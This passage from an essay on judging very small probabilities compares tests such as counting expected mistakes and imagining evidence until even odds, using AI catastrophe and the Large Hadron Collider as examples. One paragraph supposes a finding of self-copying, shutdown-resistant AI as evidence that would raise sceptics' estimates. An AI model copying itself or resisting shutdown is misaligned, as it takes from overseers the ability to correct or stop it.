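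Someone could defend the argument by limiting it to people who haven't calculated anything, but then what else could settle their credences? The philosopher David Lewis thought that a person's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of her behaviour and her evidence. If she would pay the same to avoid a 1 percent risk and a 0.1 percent risk, as many people in the payment surveys might, her behaviour fits both numbers. Dogramaci sides with critics of this approach, who reply that behaviour can't determine credences even in far tidier cases. Deriving a unique set of credences from someone's choices requires assuming that her credences obey the laws of probability, and the critics see no reason to assume this. On their view, she could have a definite credence that her choices don't reveal.

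The conclusion therefore looks plausible only for a person who has a feeling, has never reasoned from it, and would act the same way on either number. She can change that by reasoning. Ramsey saw that besides putting beliefs in order, we have to assign numbers to them "in some intelligible manner", as *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* quotes him. Two popular tests are meant to assign those numbers without relying on how likely something feels.

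### How many statements could you get right?

The equal-confidence test expresses a probability as an expected number of mistakes. In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky argues that to claim 99.99 percent confidence in something is to claim that you could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and make about one mistake. He thinks people might manage this with statements like "2 + 2 = 4" but not with statements like "53 is a prime number".

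The difference between a 0.1 percent and a 1 percent chance of AI catastrophe is easier to grasp as a count of mistakes. A person who says 0.1 percent should expect one mistake in 1,000 statements she is as sure of as she is that catastrophe won't happen, and a person who says 1 percent should expect ten. At Yudkowsky's pace of one statement every 20 seconds, 1,000 statements would take about five and a half hours, which is a sobering length of time to talk about difficult subjects with only one error.

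But the test relies on felt confidence to choose the statements. If she can't tell 99 percent from 99.9 percent, her list will contain some of each. With 500 of each kind she should expect 5.5 mistakes, which matches neither 99 percent nor 99.9 percent. Unless she writes the list and checks it, she also has to guess how many mistakes she would make, and people in the extreme-odds study would have guessed very badly. Checking helps only with statements that someone can check, and being right about capital cities is little evidence that she is right about AI.

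The statements must also be independent. A thousand statements about which numbers are prime might all depend on one method, so Yudkowsky requires a new kind of statement each time. It is hard to think of a thousand kinds of statement that are all as uncertain as a forecast about AI.

One reader's experience shows how the test can mislead. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. In a comment on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, the reader said he was ready to make a million statements as certain as "The LHC will not destroy the world" without expecting a single error. He reasoned that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Another commenter pointed out a known gap in that argument: black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while some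 of those made by the LHC might not. The reader conceded that he hadn't known of a way this could happen. Physicists had already found a different argument for the LHC's safety, so his conclusion still held, but he had felt million-to-one certainty about an argument with a gap he didn't know of.

### How much evidence would bring you to even odds?

Jaynes credited the evidence test to Good, who called it the device of imaginary results. *I need help*, a forum post by someone trying to use the test, sets out the steps. You pick a claim you think very unlikely and imagine evidence for it piling up until you are torn. You then work backwards from the strength of that evidence to the probability you must have started with.

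The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds, so a person who starts at odds of 1 to 999 needs a ratio of 999 to reach even odds. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so each toss that lands heads doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed.

| Starting probability | Statements per expected mistake | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | Heads in a row needed for even odds |
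|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 10.0 |

If a coin kept landing heads, most people could say whether they would become seriously suspicious after three heads or only after ten, even if probabilities of 10 percent and 0.1 percent mean little to them. In *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, Yudkowsky suspected that after a supposedly random coin landed heads 20 times in a row, he would feel a strong impulse to bet on heads again. If he would feel that impulse when he thought the coin was as likely to be rigged as fair, his initial probability that it was rigged was about one in a million.

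This method relies on intuition when a person decides that she is torn. People tend to neglect how unlikely a claim was to begin with, so they may feel torn too soon, as one reply to the forum post warned. Someone whose considered view is 0.1 percent, but who feels torn after only five heads, would infer a starting probability of 3 percent.

Coins also make the likelihoods unusually easy to estimate. *I need help* applies the test to whether Julius Caesar existed, which requires estimating how likely it would be for a real Caesar to have no tomb. After looking things up, the writer could think of two rulers whose bodies had been removed, out of about 350 in their lines. He had no idea how likely it would be for a reliable ancient historian never to mention a real Caesar. People make mistakes even with dice. A commenter on the LHC post recalled rolling eight sixes in nine throws and put the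 chance at about one in two million. Another calculated it as one in 200,000, so the first estimate was off by a factor of ten, as large as the gap between 1 and 0.1 percent.

For AI, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had already done part of the test. They said that a finding of self-copying, shutdown-resistant AI would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten. If 0.1 percent is really their credence, three independent findings of that strength should leave them close to even odds. If one such finding would already leave them torn, their credence was closer to 10 percent. The test is difficult to apply because nobody knows how often such findings would turn up in a world where AI causes no catastrophe.

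Yudkowsky's own use of the test depended on an even stranger likelihood. He asked how many mysterious breakdowns of the LHC it would take to make him wonder whether it was dangerous. His question relied on the theory that if a dangerous machine had ever worked, nobody would be left to notice, so survivors would only see it break down. If a harmless machine breaks down one time in five, then on that theory each breakdown multiplies the odds of danger by five, and a person who started at 0.1 percent would reach even odds between the fourth and fifth breakdown. Several commenters rejected the theory, and one thought that a device that keeps failing is no more likely to be a bomb. If that is right, no number of breakdowns would be enough, and the test can't be used to infer anyone's starting probability.

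### When the tests disagree

The two tests can give different results for the same person. In *When Not to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky admitted that he would rather prevent a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than prevent the Large Hadron Collider from running, which suggests that he thought the collider's risk was below one in a million. But he also doubted that he could make a million statements as sure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once, which suggests that he thought the risk was higher.

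A commenter showed that these attitudes are circular. Suppose one statement is drawn at random from a million that Yudkowsky holds with equal confidence, and the world is destroyed if it is false. Since he expects more than one of the million to be false, he should prefer the one-in-a-million lottery to this draw. But he would rather risk the world on any single one of the statements than on the lottery. If he swaps the lottery for the statements one at a time, he ends up preferring the draw he had just rejected.

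At least one of his judgments must be wrong, but the circle doesn't show which. The commenter blamed overconfidence and trusted the count of mistakes over the feeling about the lottery. That fits the calibration studies, but the count of mistakes can't always take priority. Yudkowsky described two conflicting demands. It is extremely hard to be right a million times in a row, which is a reason to avoid tiny probabilities. But the probabilities of rival claims can't add up to more than 1, so anyone who gives every strange claim at least a 1-in-1,000 chance will contradict themselves once there are more than 1,000 claims of which only one can be true.

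Yudkowsky's advice was mostly to avoid inventing numbers where no numerical method produced them. One commenter disagreed and recommended inventing a number, then revising it as soon as it seems to conflict with one's other numbers. This seems the better policy as long as people do revise, since Yudkowsky noticed his own inconsistency only because he had compared two numbers. Shafer and Tversky, in *Weighing Evidence*, describe assessing probability as a thought experiment in which we question our own minds, and asking the same question in two ways at least exposes some of the bad answers.

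### An argument that might be wrong

Even a carefully calculated tiny probability is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving the chance of a catastrophe really gives the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The chance a reader should care about is

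P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The case where the argument is right adds about 0.000001 to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

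The total would be practically the same if the argument had put the risk at one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford about the LHC. Someone who thinks the argument has even a small chance of being wrong gains nothing from being able to tell 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁴⁰.

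Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. They cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get, and studies suggesting that hospitals get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. They also split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. If the theory has a 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculations each have a 99 percent chance, the argument has about a 2 percent chance of being flawed.

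A commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* objected that the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one are "nearly impossible to determine". He added that the LHC safety papers had received far more scrutiny than the average paper. Both points are fair, and they mean that the formula also depends on intuition. But the formula uses probabilities like 1 or 10 percent, which people may judge less badly than one in a million.

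This argument could greatly raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose her arguments put the risk at 0.1 percent, but she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they are wrong, and that the risk is 10 percent if they are. Her overall credence should then be about 1.1 percent. She gets there mostly by multiplying two coarse judgments, without having to feel the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent. The result is still rough. If each of the 10 percent figures could be anywhere from 3 to 30 percent, the total could be from about 0.2 to 9 percent.

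A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. In the one-in-a-million example, two independent arguments would both be wrong only one time in 10,000. If the risk of catastrophe were still 1 percent when both were wrong, the total risk would fall to about two in a million.

### Which way the error runs

Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake behind an extremely low estimate is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any other figure would be higher. For estimates in general, they accept the objection to the flawed-argument calculation that a mistake could just as easily have made the figure too high. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a 2010 forum post, explains the adjustment as a return to what a person believed before seeing the argument. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and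 the model turns out to be broken, we go back to our earlier estimate, which was perhaps 50 percent.

The post makes an exception for lotteries. If Bob is one of a billion players, his chance is one in a billion even if we have misunderstood how the lottery works, because a mistake is as likely to favour any other player as him. So doubt about the argument for a tiny estimate raises that estimate only if the person would have given a higher one without the argument. For AI catastrophe, that depends on what a reasonable person would believe before hearing any arguments, and people disagree about that as much as about the arguments.

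The dispute is different when the error is in the forecaster's sense of the numbers, as in the precautionary argument for treating a forecast of 0.000001 percent as if it were 0.001 percent. Pinsent thinks such forecasts are mostly too high. He anticipated the objection that a few forecasts that were too low would be enough to make us neglect a serious risk, and replied that a few mistakes don't affect a median.

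Morris gives a reason to think both errors happen. People mostly ignore very unlikely events, but overweight them when asked about them. If so, a forecaster answering a survey on extinction probably errs upwards, as Pinsent thinks, while an official who has never considered the risk errs downwards.

The two mistakes have very different consequences, so their frequency isn't all that matters. If half the people who say 0.001 percent really mean 0.000001 percent, taking them at their word overstates their average belief only twofold. If half the people who say 0.000001 percent really mean 0.001 percent, taking them at their word understates it about 500-fold. Even if just one in a hundred makes that second mistake, the average is 11 times the stated figure, while the median still equals the stated figure. So Pinsent could be right about which mistake is more common even if the advocates of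 precaution are right about which is worse.

That still doesn't justify treating the lower number as the higher one. Multiplying by 11 is much less than multiplying by 1,000, which would be right only if nearly everyone had made the mistake. A rule of rounding up would also have to apply to good outcomes. A commenter on *When Not to Use Probabilities* guessed that the LHC was at least as likely to save the world, perhaps through a discovery that prevents a later catastrophe, as to destroy it. Someone who rounds a one-in-100-million chance of disaster up to one in 100,000 because she can't tell them apart has the same reason to round up the chance of a rescue.
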